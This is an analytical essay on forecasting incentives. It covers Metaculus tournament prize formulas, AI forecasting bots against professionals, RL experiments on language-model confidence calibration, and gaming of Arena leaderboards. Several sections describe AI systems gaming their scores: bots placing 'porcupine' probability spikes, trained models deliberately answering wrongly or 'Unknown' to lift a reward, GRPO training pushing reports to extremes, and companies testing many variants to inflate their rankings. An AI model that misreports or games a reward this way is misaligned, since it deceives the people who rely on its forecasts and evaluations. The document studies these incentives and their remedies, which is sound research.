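Metaculus calls its system "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, and the table supports this claim for successful entrants. Misreporting raises the expected prize by less than 1% for the forecaster with 300 points and by less than 0.01% for the one with 1,200. The claim is wrong under both formulas for an entrant with no points, who can't win less than nothing and so may as well gamble. In 2025, Metaculus also stopped paying prizes under $50, which gives an entrant heading for $40 a similar reason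 to take a risk.

Because the prize pool is fixed, an entrant who already takes most of the money has little left to win and a lot to lose, which discourages leaders from taking risks. With rivals' totals held fixed, extra variance raises an entrant's expected share only if that share is below a quarter. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, applied the squared formula to past tournaments and found that the top forecaster would have received 21% of the pool on average, so nearly everyone in a typical tournament would gain from extra variance, if only slightly.

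Metaculus considered paying forecasters in proportion to their total scores, which would have removed most of this bias. It rejected the idea because it would have spread the money too thinly to give the best forecasters a substantial reward. That aim conflicts with making honest forecasts the best strategy.

The formula it replaced was much worse in this respect. It made each prize proportional to the exponential of a total based on the log score, multiplied by the share of the tournament the entrant had covered. Taking the exponential undoes the logarithm, so on any one question the prize rose at least in proportion to the probability given to the outcome. An entrant too small to affect the overall pool would therefore maximize their expected prize by reporting 0 or 1 on every question. Metaculus' FAQ uses that kind of score, the plain probability given to the outcome, as an example of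 an improper rule. Under the old formula, the best forecaster took 41% of the money on average, and in some tournaments one person took more than 90%.

### Bots against professionals in 2026

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI systems. The entrants are "bots", programs that typically search the news, ask one or more language models the question, and submit a forecast without human help.

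*FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, with 173 bots, 297 scored questions and $50,000 in prizes. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answered 99 of the same questions and had three days for each. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

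To compare the two groups, Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one and did the same for ten of the best bots. It chose those ten by their results on questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get into the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. The score for each question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities (or, for numerical questions, the probability densities) that the two teams gave to the outcome.

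Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the same comparison for the following season:

| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bots | 173 | 274 |
| Professionals' lead over the ten-bot team, points per question | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| p-value for the lead | 0.247 (one-sided) | 0.935 (two-sided) |
| Professionals among the ten best individuals | 9 | 6 |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points is tiny, equivalent to giving the actual outcome of every question a probability of 0.702 when the bots gave it 0.700. In the second quarter of 2025 the lead was 20 points, equivalent to 0.855 against 0.700. With a p-value of 0.935, the summer gap could easily be due to luck. The teams may still differ, because 100 or so questions are too few to distinguish a tie from a modest lead for either side. In spring, for example, the 95% confidence interval ran from a lead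 of about 5 points for the professionals to a lead of about 2 points for the bots.

The choice of score also matters when results are this close. In spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals would have won comfortably if the contest had counted the number of questions won.

Bots have also been doing well against the public in the Metaculus Cup, a contest that runs three times a year with a $5,000 prize pool. De Neufville (2026), who works with the forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a Preseen bot came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes led with 661 points against 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. Simpler bots did less well. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports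 that a Metaculus bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet would have placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup.

Bots can't win money in the Cup, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament*. The squared prize formula gives human entrants a reason to care about their score as well as their rank, but a company that enters a bot for publicity benefits only from its rank. Sempere and Lawsen warned in 2021 that a well-designed prize won't keep entrants honest if a high rank is worth more to them than the prize.

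### Do close results tempt bots to bluff?

None of the ten best bots in the spring tournament was clearly better than the others. Their average scores ranged from 13 to 19 points per question, and the confidence interval for each was typically about 8.5 points wide. The winner, GreeneiBot2, finished with 5,442 points and the runner-up, Preseen-Atlas, with 5,293.

Suppose a bot is in the runner-up's position, 149 points behind with five questions left, and both bots give each event a 70% chance. If both report 0.70, the order won't change. If the trailing bot bluffs by reporting 0.99, it gains about 35 points each time the event happens and loses about 340 each time it doesn't. It would take the lead if all five events happened, which has a 17% chance. If only first place paid, its developer would therefore do better to bluff. Under Metaculus' squared formula, the same bluff would cut the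 bot's expected prize by about 14%. A narrow gap encourages bluffing only if a small difference in score makes a large difference to the reward, and under this formula the runner-up's prize would have been only 5% smaller than the winner's.

Monroe and colleagues' theorem that two close entrants will forecast almost honestly is little reassurance about a field of 173 or 274 bots. Developers who want the title more than the money have a strong reason to add variance, and they would lose less by doing so when results are noisier.

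There is little sign so far that bot makers bluff. When Metaculus asked spring's bot makers what others should learn from their experience, the 37 replies included advice to keep bots calibrated and avoid overconfidence. Respondents disagreed about whether to push forecasts towards 0 or 1. We would expect such answers from people trying to score well under a proper rule. They are weak evidence about bluffing, though, since a developer who had found a profitable bluff might not want to share it.

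The spring analysis did find one way developers inflated their scores. Some questions have whole-number answers, such as the number of aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, but Metaculus had set them up as continuous. Some bots put all their probability into narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". The score depends on the probability density at the outcome, so concentrating the same probability in a tenth of the range can add more than 100 points on one question. Humans can't easily do this because they draw their forecasts on a screen.

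Metaculus treats the spikes as an exploit and converts such questions to a discrete format when it finds them. The spikes distorted the comparison between bots and people, but they weren't misreports in the sense used here, because a forecaster who knows that Airbus can't deliver 61.5 aircraft believes that values between whole numbers have zero probability.

### One developer with several bots

Another strategy is to enter a contest under several names, which software makes much easier. A person has to write a set of forecasts for each name, but a developer can copy a bot in seconds and change a few of its reports.

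Suppose three questions in a tournament are toss-ups. A developer enters eight copies of the same bot and has each report a different combination of 0.99s and 0.01s on those questions. One copy is bound to be right on all three, and it scores about 205 points more than it would have by reporting 0.5. That is more than the gap between first and second place in the spring tournament. The other seven copies lose heavily, but this doesn't matter in a contest that rewards only the top places. Each further toss-up doubles the number of copies needed and adds another 68 points to the winning copy's gain.

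The squared formula reduces the benefit but doesn't remove it. If the bot would otherwise have finished with 5,000 points, the lucky copy's extra 205 would raise its prize by about 8%, provided the developer could collect on that copy and ignore the rest.

A developer could also raise a bot's score by entering other bots designed to forecast badly. The peer score compares each entrant with the average of the others, so one terrible forecast raises everyone else's score on that question. Sempere and Lawsen describe this attack for human accounts. It works best when the main account answers questions that few others do. In a bot tournament where nearly every entrant answers every question, the bad forecasts raise the rivals' scores too, and the ranking stays the same.

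Metaculus' rules partly address the problem. The general contest rules, last modified by Metaculus (2025), disqualify anyone who enters more than once. The first bot tournament, in 2024, allowed only one bot per person or team. The rules for spring 2026, in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, allow one "prize-eligible" bot per user, which seems to leave room for others that can't win money. This rule closes the loophole only if developers must say in advance which bot is eligible. Even then, developers can still gain prestige by advertising whichever of their bots came top.

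Developers can have innocent reasons to run several bots, such as comparing two designs. Two of the ten best bots in spring, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, carry the same company's name, and nothing in the published results suggests that they coordinated their forecasts. But no published study seems to have checked any tournament for bots that coordinate or bluff. Bots would be easier to study than people, because the 2026 rules require developers to let Metaculus inspect their code, and a bot's logs can record both the probability its model produced and the one it submitted.

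## Experiments on AI forecasters rewarded by a score

Tournament bots run on language models, which may have learned during training to misreport. Several experiments show that models misreport when trained on a score that rewards dishonest forecasts. There is almost no evidence on whether models misreport when someone only tells them about such a score, or on whether they ever misreport knowingly.

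### How a reward changes a report

In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a model reports 70% in some attempts and 90% in others, and the 90% reports score higher on average. After enough updates, the model will mostly report 90%, even without any information about the scoring rule.

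Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states its confidence, this reward doesn't depend on that number, so nothing in training pushes the model to state it honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared this reward with one that subtracts a Brier penalty. The second reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence.

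They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on maths problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In HotpotQA training they often removed paragraphs that the model needed, so that it would have something to be unsure about. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

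| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

A model with 63% accuracy would get an error of 0.37 by claiming to be certain of every answer. The right-or-wrong reward still lowered the calibration error on these tasks because the model got more answers right. On six other datasets, where training on HotpotQA barely changed the model's accuracy, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. With the Brier penalty, it fell to 0.21.

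Damani and colleagues also prompted the Brier-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty, but most of the improvement came from the reward. The same prompt cut the other model's HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 without any analysis.

### When the forecaster can choose to be wrong

Proper scores assume that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. A model that states its confidence in its own answer can affect the outcome by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score.

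The reward used by Damani and colleagues removes the incentive to make a deliberate mistake. An honest model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never less than the zero it would get for a deliberate mistake. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for honesty is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. For example, a model with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.08 if it answers honestly, so it would score higher on average by making a deliberate mistake.

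Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested this on Qwen 2.5 3B. When they rewarded only the Brier score or only the log score, accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset. With the doubled Brier penalty, the model gave up selectively on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs:

| Question difficulty | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, doubled Brier penalty |
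|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 53% |
| Medium | 43% | 23% |
| Hard | 21% | 10% |

Accuracy also collapsed on a set of difficult maths problems, but barely changed on an easier set or on the standard version of HotpotQA. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. In such cases it reported its confidence honestly but misreported its answer.

### Training on real events

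A proper score should be safer when a model forecasts something it can't change, such as an election result. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from the news. They used five strictly proper scores as rewards and tested the trained models on 965 other questions. Training with any of the five improved the Brier score, from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173.

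Calibration varied more. The calibration error was 0.110 before training and 0.043 after training on the log score, but still 0.095 after training on a score called Beta(8,8). That score penalises mistakes mainly when the probabilities are near 50%, and gives nearly the same result for a report of 5% as for one of 15%. Honest reports still earn the best expected score under it, but honesty about unlikely events improves the score so little that it provides only a weak training signal. The main comparison used one training run per score, so the smaller differences between the other four scores (0.043 to 0.057) may be noise.

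An improper reward can also be better than no training on confidence. *LoVeC* (2025) trained models to state their confidence in long answers, using rewards based on the log score, the squared error and the absolute error. All three, including the improper absolute-error reward, brought confidence closer to factual accuracy, although the log reward worked best.

### How dividing by the spread undoes a proper score

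Even with a proper score, the training algorithm can reward dishonest forecasts. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm, generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division causes the problem because the standard deviation depends on whether the event happened. Subtracting the average is harmless, since it leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged.

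Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and a model's three attempts report 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better:

| Report | Reward minus average, event happens | Reward minus average, event doesn't happen | Expected value before dividing | Expected value after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.063 | +0.137 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
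| 0.7 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.8 | +0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

Before the division, the honest report has the highest expected value. Reporting 0.8 instead gains a little if the event happens and loses much more if it doesn't, which is why the Brier score rewards honest reports. But the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.049 if the event happens and 0.114 if it doesn't. Dividing by these standard deviations shrinks the loss more than twice as much as the gain, so 0.8 becomes the best report.

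The same thing happens with the log score. If the reports in a group are close together, any smooth score is nearly a straight line across them. After the division, a report r is therefore worth about (r − m)/s if the event happens and −(r − m)/s if it doesn't, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's reports. Its expected value is

(2p − 1)(r − m)/s.

This is linear in r, so dividing by the spread in effect replaces a proper score with the absolute error, and training pushes the reports towards 0 or 1.

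This reward is relative, but it isn't a rank, because it still depends on how far apart the answers are. A reward based on rank would have the same fault in this example. The report of 0.8 would come first if the event happened and last if it didn't. Its average place would be 1.6, compared with 2 for the honest report. Both methods ignore the fact that a confident mistake lowers the score more than a confident success raises it.

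Bereket and Leskovec (2025) discovered the problem in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* and traced it to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They first simulated events in 20 categories, each with a true probability. The simulated model could report anything from 1% to 99%. With standard GRPO, it ended up reporting 1% for every category whose true probability was below one half and 99% for every category above it.

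They then trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, to predict the results of real biology experiments, namely whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in cells. The reward was the log score:

| Training method | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO, which doesn't divide | 0.040 | 68% |
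| PPO, which doesn't divide | 0.038 | 67% |

A team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. But the comparison may overstate the problem a careful team would see. Bereket and Leskovec chose the best version of each of the other three models but took the GRPO model from the same late stage of training, although its validation score had begun to fall much earlier.

The effect also appears in forecasts of world events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a modified version. In a more controlled test, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open model, with and without the division on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, then tested it on later events. Whether the reward was the Brier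 score or the log score, the division made the model's forecasts too extreme, which significantly worsened its performance on both scores. Accuracy did not change significantly.

Ye and colleagues also extend the theory to questions with several possible outcomes. With large groups, the division pulls the model towards giving each outcome a probability proportional to its true probability divided by the spread of the rewards when that outcome occurs. Depending on those spreads, this can make a forecast overconfident, flatten it, or shift probability to the wrong outcome.

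The remedy is easy: leave out the division. Damani, Turtel, Tan and their colleagues all did so.

### Rewards based on rank

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, come closest to rewarding a model by rank. They wanted people to be able to use a model's confidence to decide which answers to trust and which to pass to a human. Their training method pools 1,536 answers, sorts them by stated confidence, and gives each a weight that grows with its rank. The model gains an answer's weight if the answer is right and loses that weight if it is wrong.

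If an answer has probability p of being right and the other answers' stated confidence is held fixed, its expected reward is 2p − 1 times its weight. This is highest at the very top of the ranking if p is above one half and at the very bottom if p is below it, so the reward for a single answer encourages exaggeration. Across the whole pool, though, the total reward is highest when the answers are ranked by their chance of being right, whether or not the stated confidences match those chances.

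The results fit this. Luo and colleagues compared their reward with the Brier-based one on Qwen2.5-7B:

| | Rank-based reward | Brier-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Calibration error, maths | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy of the most confident tenth, HotpotQA | 66.0% | 53.5% |
| Accuracy of the most confident tenth, maths | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Luo and colleagues argue that deciding which answers to keep depends on the order of a model's confidence scores, and the HotpotQA results support them. Their medical test is less convincing. They set each model a target of 75% accuracy on the exam questions it chose to answer. The rank-trained model reached 78.9% on about 38 answers, and the Brier-trained one reached 72.2% on about 18. With so few answers, the difference could easily be luck. Anyone who reads the rank-trained model's "90%" as a probability will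 also be misled.

Other researchers use comparisons between answers in a similar way. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises a model unless its confidence in better answers exceeds its confidence in worse ones by some margin. *RRC* (2026) rewards a response by the number of other responses to the same prompt that it beats. In *Remedy-R* (2025), a model that grades translations earns a point for putting two translations in the same order as human judges did, and a further term pulls its grades towards the human ones. All of these concern the quality of answers, and there seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained a model to forecast events and rewarded it by AUC or by its rank among rival forecasters.

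Developers may create such a reward by accident when they build several forecasters and keep the one that tops a benchmark. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that this favours overconfident models, especially when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose every answer on a benchmark depends on who wins a toss-up election. A model that reports 0.5 on every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. Two rivals assume opposite winners and report 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly, so one scores 0.01 and the other 0.81. One of the overconfident models is certain to come top, though each has a worse expected score of 0.41. This argument is sound, but it is not an experiment and does not show how often selection has favoured overconfident models in practice.

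### Telling a model about the score

No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether a language model changes its probabilities when told it is in a winner-take-all contest. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could give a model the same questions twice, once with a reward based on its own Brier score and once with a prize only for first place.

Some researchers have told models about other scores. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks models for probabilities about patients, with and without telling them that squared error will determine their grade. Since that score is proper, knowing about it gives an honest model no reason to change its report. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tells models that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. A model should then abstain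 if its chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ), but the confidence it states doesn't affect its payoff, so it has no reason to misreport it.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a pilot study, offered models a payoff that rewards extreme stakes. Three models predicted whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In the control condition, they only predicted right or wrong. In the betting condition, they started with 1,000,000 fictional coins and also staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, and the prompt told them to maximise their final balance.

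The models were right 79.1% of the time without betting and 81.5% with it. With nine runs per condition, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Models that bet improved more between the first and last rounds (12.0 percentage points versus 2.9), partly because they started about four points lower.

The stakes were more informative. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, and those with stakes of at least 40,000 coins were right 99% of the time (168 out of 170). Part of this pattern may be because the models grew richer and more accurate over the rounds. But accuracy in the last round averaged only 87%, so the models must also have placed their largest bets on the safer predictions.

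At even odds, a prediction with probability p of being right earns an average of 2p − 1 coins per coin staked. A model trying to maximise its expected balance should therefore put the largest permitted stakes on its surest predictions and one coin on each of the others. In the first round, that would mean about ten large bets out of 150. The models spread their coins much more widely, as a cautious bettor would, which made the stakes a useful guide to their confidence. The stakes ranked the predictions but didn't give their probabilities, since even the smallest bets were right about three quarters of the time. Neither condition asked for a probability, so the pilot doesn't show whether the payoff would have changed the probabilities the models reported.

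### Do models misreport knowingly?

A model misreports knowingly only if it holds one probability and reports another because of the score. Bereket and Leskovec's simulated model can't do this, because it is little more than a table of numbers for each category. It still learned to report 99% for events with a 60% chance, so extreme misreporting alone is not a sign of intent.

A language model's written reasoning sometimes conflicts with the forecast it reports. The GRPO-trained model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* concluded one forecast with "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." The wording expresses a doubt that the probability doesn't reflect. But the quoted reasoning doesn't mention a reward, so the mismatch could equally be a habit left over from training.

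The selective failures that Tan and colleagues found look more deliberate, because a model that answers "Unknown" mainly on hard questions needs some internal signal of which questions it is likely to get wrong. However, training could have linked that signal to "Unknown" without the model representing the scoring rule.

The training experiments compared models' reports with what happened. This shows that the reports were wrong, but not that they differed from the models' beliefs. Stronger evidence of dishonesty would require a separate measurement of belief. Researchers could ask the trained model for the same probability in a setting where no score applies, or try to read it from the model's internal activity, and then check whether it differs from the scored report only when misreporting improves the score.

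## Forecasting and gaming the rankings of AI labs and models

The invented question about three AI labs on a leaderboard resembles real ones, and people bet money on some of them. Most of these real questions depend on Arena (formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena), a website where users type in a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores and ranks the models by score.

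### How forecasting sites and markets settle the question

Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) asked which organisation would lead Arena's text leaderboard on 13 November 2026. If models from different organisations tied, the one with the higher Arena score would count as first or, if the scores were also equal, the one with more votes. In January 2026 the crowd gave Google a 41% chance, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14%, Anthropic 13%, Chinese organisations 10% and everyone else 2%.

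Google held the top two places in that week's table, so the question should have resolved to Google. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, lists Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,526 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,522, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder (1,511) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (1,507). The crowd's January forecast has a Brier score of 0.43 for this outcome, compared with 0.83 for a forecast that gave all six answers equal probability.

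The question had tie-breaks because it used a column called "Rank (UB)", in which models shared a place if Arena's margins of error couldn't separate them. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Arena no longer gave two models the same rank. Under the old method, Muse Wonder would probably have tied with Google's two models for first place, and Google would have won on score.

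Prediction markets use the same leaderboard with different small print. A contract pays $1 if the named company wins, so a trader who thinks Google has a 50% chance should buy at 41 cents and sell at 60. The rules for Polymarket's end-of-year market appear on Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, and those for an earlier market on second place on Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December?*. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* treated ties differently from both. An honest probability for Google therefore means something slightly different in each case:

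| Question | If models tie | What an honest probability for Google covers |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open, first place | Higher score wins, then more votes | A Google model comes first after tie-breaks |
| Polymarket, "best" company, end of 2026 | Higher unrounded score wins, then alphabetical order of companies | The same, including exact ties with companies later in the alphabet |
| Polymarket, "second best" company, end of 2025 | Alphabetical order of companies | A Google model comes second, whoever comes first |
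| Robinhood, best AI, end of 2025 | Every contract pays nothing | A Google model comes first alone |

The "second best" market is the easiest to misread. It resolves to the company that owns the second-ranked model, so one company can be both best and second best. Google held both places in mid-November 2026, although a ranking of companies would have put Meta second. A forecaster could therefore honestly give Google an 80% chance of being best and a 50% chance of being second best.

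On Robinhood, a forecaster who expected a tie with probability 10% should have given the companies probabilities adding up to only 90%. The time of day can matter too. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract also uses the Arena leaderboard, but it expires at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time, whereas Polymarket checks at noon. If Arena updated the leaderboard in between, the two markets could pay out on different companies.

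### The best lab and the top of the leaderboard

On 13 October 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported Polymarket's odds for the best AI model of the month: Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI under 1%. If that market followed the same rules as the end-of-year one, traders were betting only on which company would top one table on one day, though the article treated the odds as the market's judgement of each company's strength in AI development.

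Arena's other tables for mid-November ranked the labs differently. Anthropic took the first three places for front-end web development and the first two for agents (models that carry out tasks using tools). OpenAI had no model in the text top ten, but its models came fifth and sixth for front-end development. IT之家 also cautions that the rankings reflect users' preferences and don't measure absolute ability.

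The closing date also affected the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September with 1,509 points, and Gemini 4 Argon overtook it four days later with 1,525 (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*). If Good Judgment Open's question had closed at the end of September, the answer would have been Anthropic.

The choice of settings can also matter. Polymarket's main market uses Arena's table without "style control", an adjustment for features such as answer length. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes a market for the end of 2025 that uses the same table with the adjustment on.

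These rankings reflect small differences in quality. On Arena's scale, Gemini 4 Carbon's 19-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 means voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 53% of the time. Hays and colleagues found that the first-ranked model would beat the twentieth only 58% of the time.

Grading forecasters only on whether they name the leader discards most of what they know. In the month before the January snapshot, the Good Judgment Open crowd lowered its estimate of Google's chance of leading by 12 percentage points and raised OpenAI's by 11. A forecaster whose estimates matched the crowd's throughout that month would have named Google the whole time.

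A top-pick score can also make a slight preference look like a firm disagreement. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a Kalshi market on which company will lead LiveBench, a separate benchmark, for coding at the end of 2026. Traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight experts gave OpenAI a median of 36.7% and Anthropic 35.0%. If Anthropic wins, a top-pick score will give the panel no credit, just as if it had been certain of OpenAI. Asking for probabilities avoids this problem by recording that the panel rated the two companies almost equally likely to win.

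### Picking the best of many noisy scores

A forecaster predicting the leaderboard also has to consider how companies might game it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on Arena and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and no academic lab tested any.

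Testing several variants and publishing only the best score raises a company's score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests two copies of a model whose true score is 1,500, and luck in the votes gives each copy either 1,494 or 1,506 with equal probability. The better result is 1,506 unless both copies are unlucky, so it averages 0.75 × 1,506 + 0.25 × 1,494 = 1,503, which is three points above the model's true score.

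With more copies, the gain grows. Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of error of ±10 points after 4,273 votes, which suggests a standard deviation of about 6 points after 3,000. If scores follow a bell curve with that spread, the expected best score is:

| Identical copies tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,503 |
| 10 | 1,509 |
| 27 | 1,512 |
| 50 | 1,513 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

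Arena's operators disputed much of the paper. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is right, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table above supports LMArena on this point, because gains of 50 or 100 points would require variants that differ much more than voting noise can explain.

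If the variants do differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Suppose a company tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, with the same voting noise as before. The variant with the best measured score will appear about 23 points better than the average one. About 17 of those points reflect real quality and 6 are luck. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best models is good, which is a reasonable defense of the 17 points that reflect real quality.

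Even LMArena's 11 points would have lifted the tenth-placed model to fourth in the mid-November table. The advantage shrinks as new users vote, but if LMArena keeps the old votes, halving it takes another 3,000. So a company that launches a model shortly before a market closes could still benefit.

Testing may also help companies by giving them data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena.

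Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every test result permanently and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. LMArena kept private testing but planned to state explicitly that every company could use it. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena also planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label and, by the calculation above, still gain about nine points from luck. IT之家 reported that Arena listed a new Google model as "preliminary" in September 2026, but that may only mean that the model had few votes.

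Hays and colleagues point out that a simpler remedy is to discard the votes from private testing and calculate the public score from new votes alone. Companies could still use private tests to find their best model, but its public score wouldn't benefit from good luck in those tests.

### Entering near-copies of the same model

Even without private testing, a company can get several chances at first place by publicly entering near-copies of one model. In an example from Hays and colleagues, n companies each have one equally good model. If one company enters k copies of its model, its chance of finishing first is k/(k + n − 1). With ten companies, entering five copies raises that chance from 10% to 36%.

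They prove that this is a general problem with Arena's method of ranking, even if voters behave exactly as its statistical model assumes. An extra copy gives the company another random draw, and so another chance to win, but it also slightly changes every other model's score by giving each a new opponent. With enough models and votes, the extra draw matters more, provided the company has a real chance of both winning and losing.

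In simulations using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026, a single copy raised certain models by seven or more places on some leaderboards. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards, such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard and mostly disappeared for the top models, which have few places left to gain. But a move from second to first is enough to change the outcome of a bet on first place.

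The proposed solution, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score of any model the company ranked above it.

Suppose a company enters two identical copies and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1,052 and copy 2 scores 1,069, the cap reduces copy 2 to 1,052. If the scores are the other way round, copy 1 keeps its 1,069. Either way, the company's best score is copy 1's score. Because the company can't predict which copy will score higher, it can expect no better a result than if it had entered one copy. Arena doesn't need to identify copies, which would be difficult because companies could disguise them with small changes.

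Hays and colleagues prove that a company can gain very little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, however it ranks its models. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes would halve it. If every company ranks its own models correctly, the caps also can't increase the largest error in the scores. In simulations, entering copies of a model gained almost nothing on average, although a few models rose by up to about two places. The overall ranking was more accurate than Arena's unless companies ranked their own models very inaccurately.

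The proposal also gives companies something new to misreport, which is the ranking of their own models. In the paper's example, a company has a closed model and a slightly worse open-weight model, which anyone can download. Neither can top the overall leaderboard, but the open-weight model could lead among open-weight models. If the company honestly ranks the closed model higher, an unlucky score for the closed model will also lower the open-weight model's standing.

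Some invented numbers show how much an honest ranking could lower the company's chance of winning. Suppose the true scores are 1,402 for the closed model and 1,400 for the open-weight one, each measured with a standard deviation of 6, and the best open-weight rival has scored 1,400. If the company ranks its models honestly, it wins the open-weight category only if both score above 1,400, which has a 32% chance. If it falsely ranks the open-weight model first, only that model has to score above 1,400, and the chance rises to 50%.

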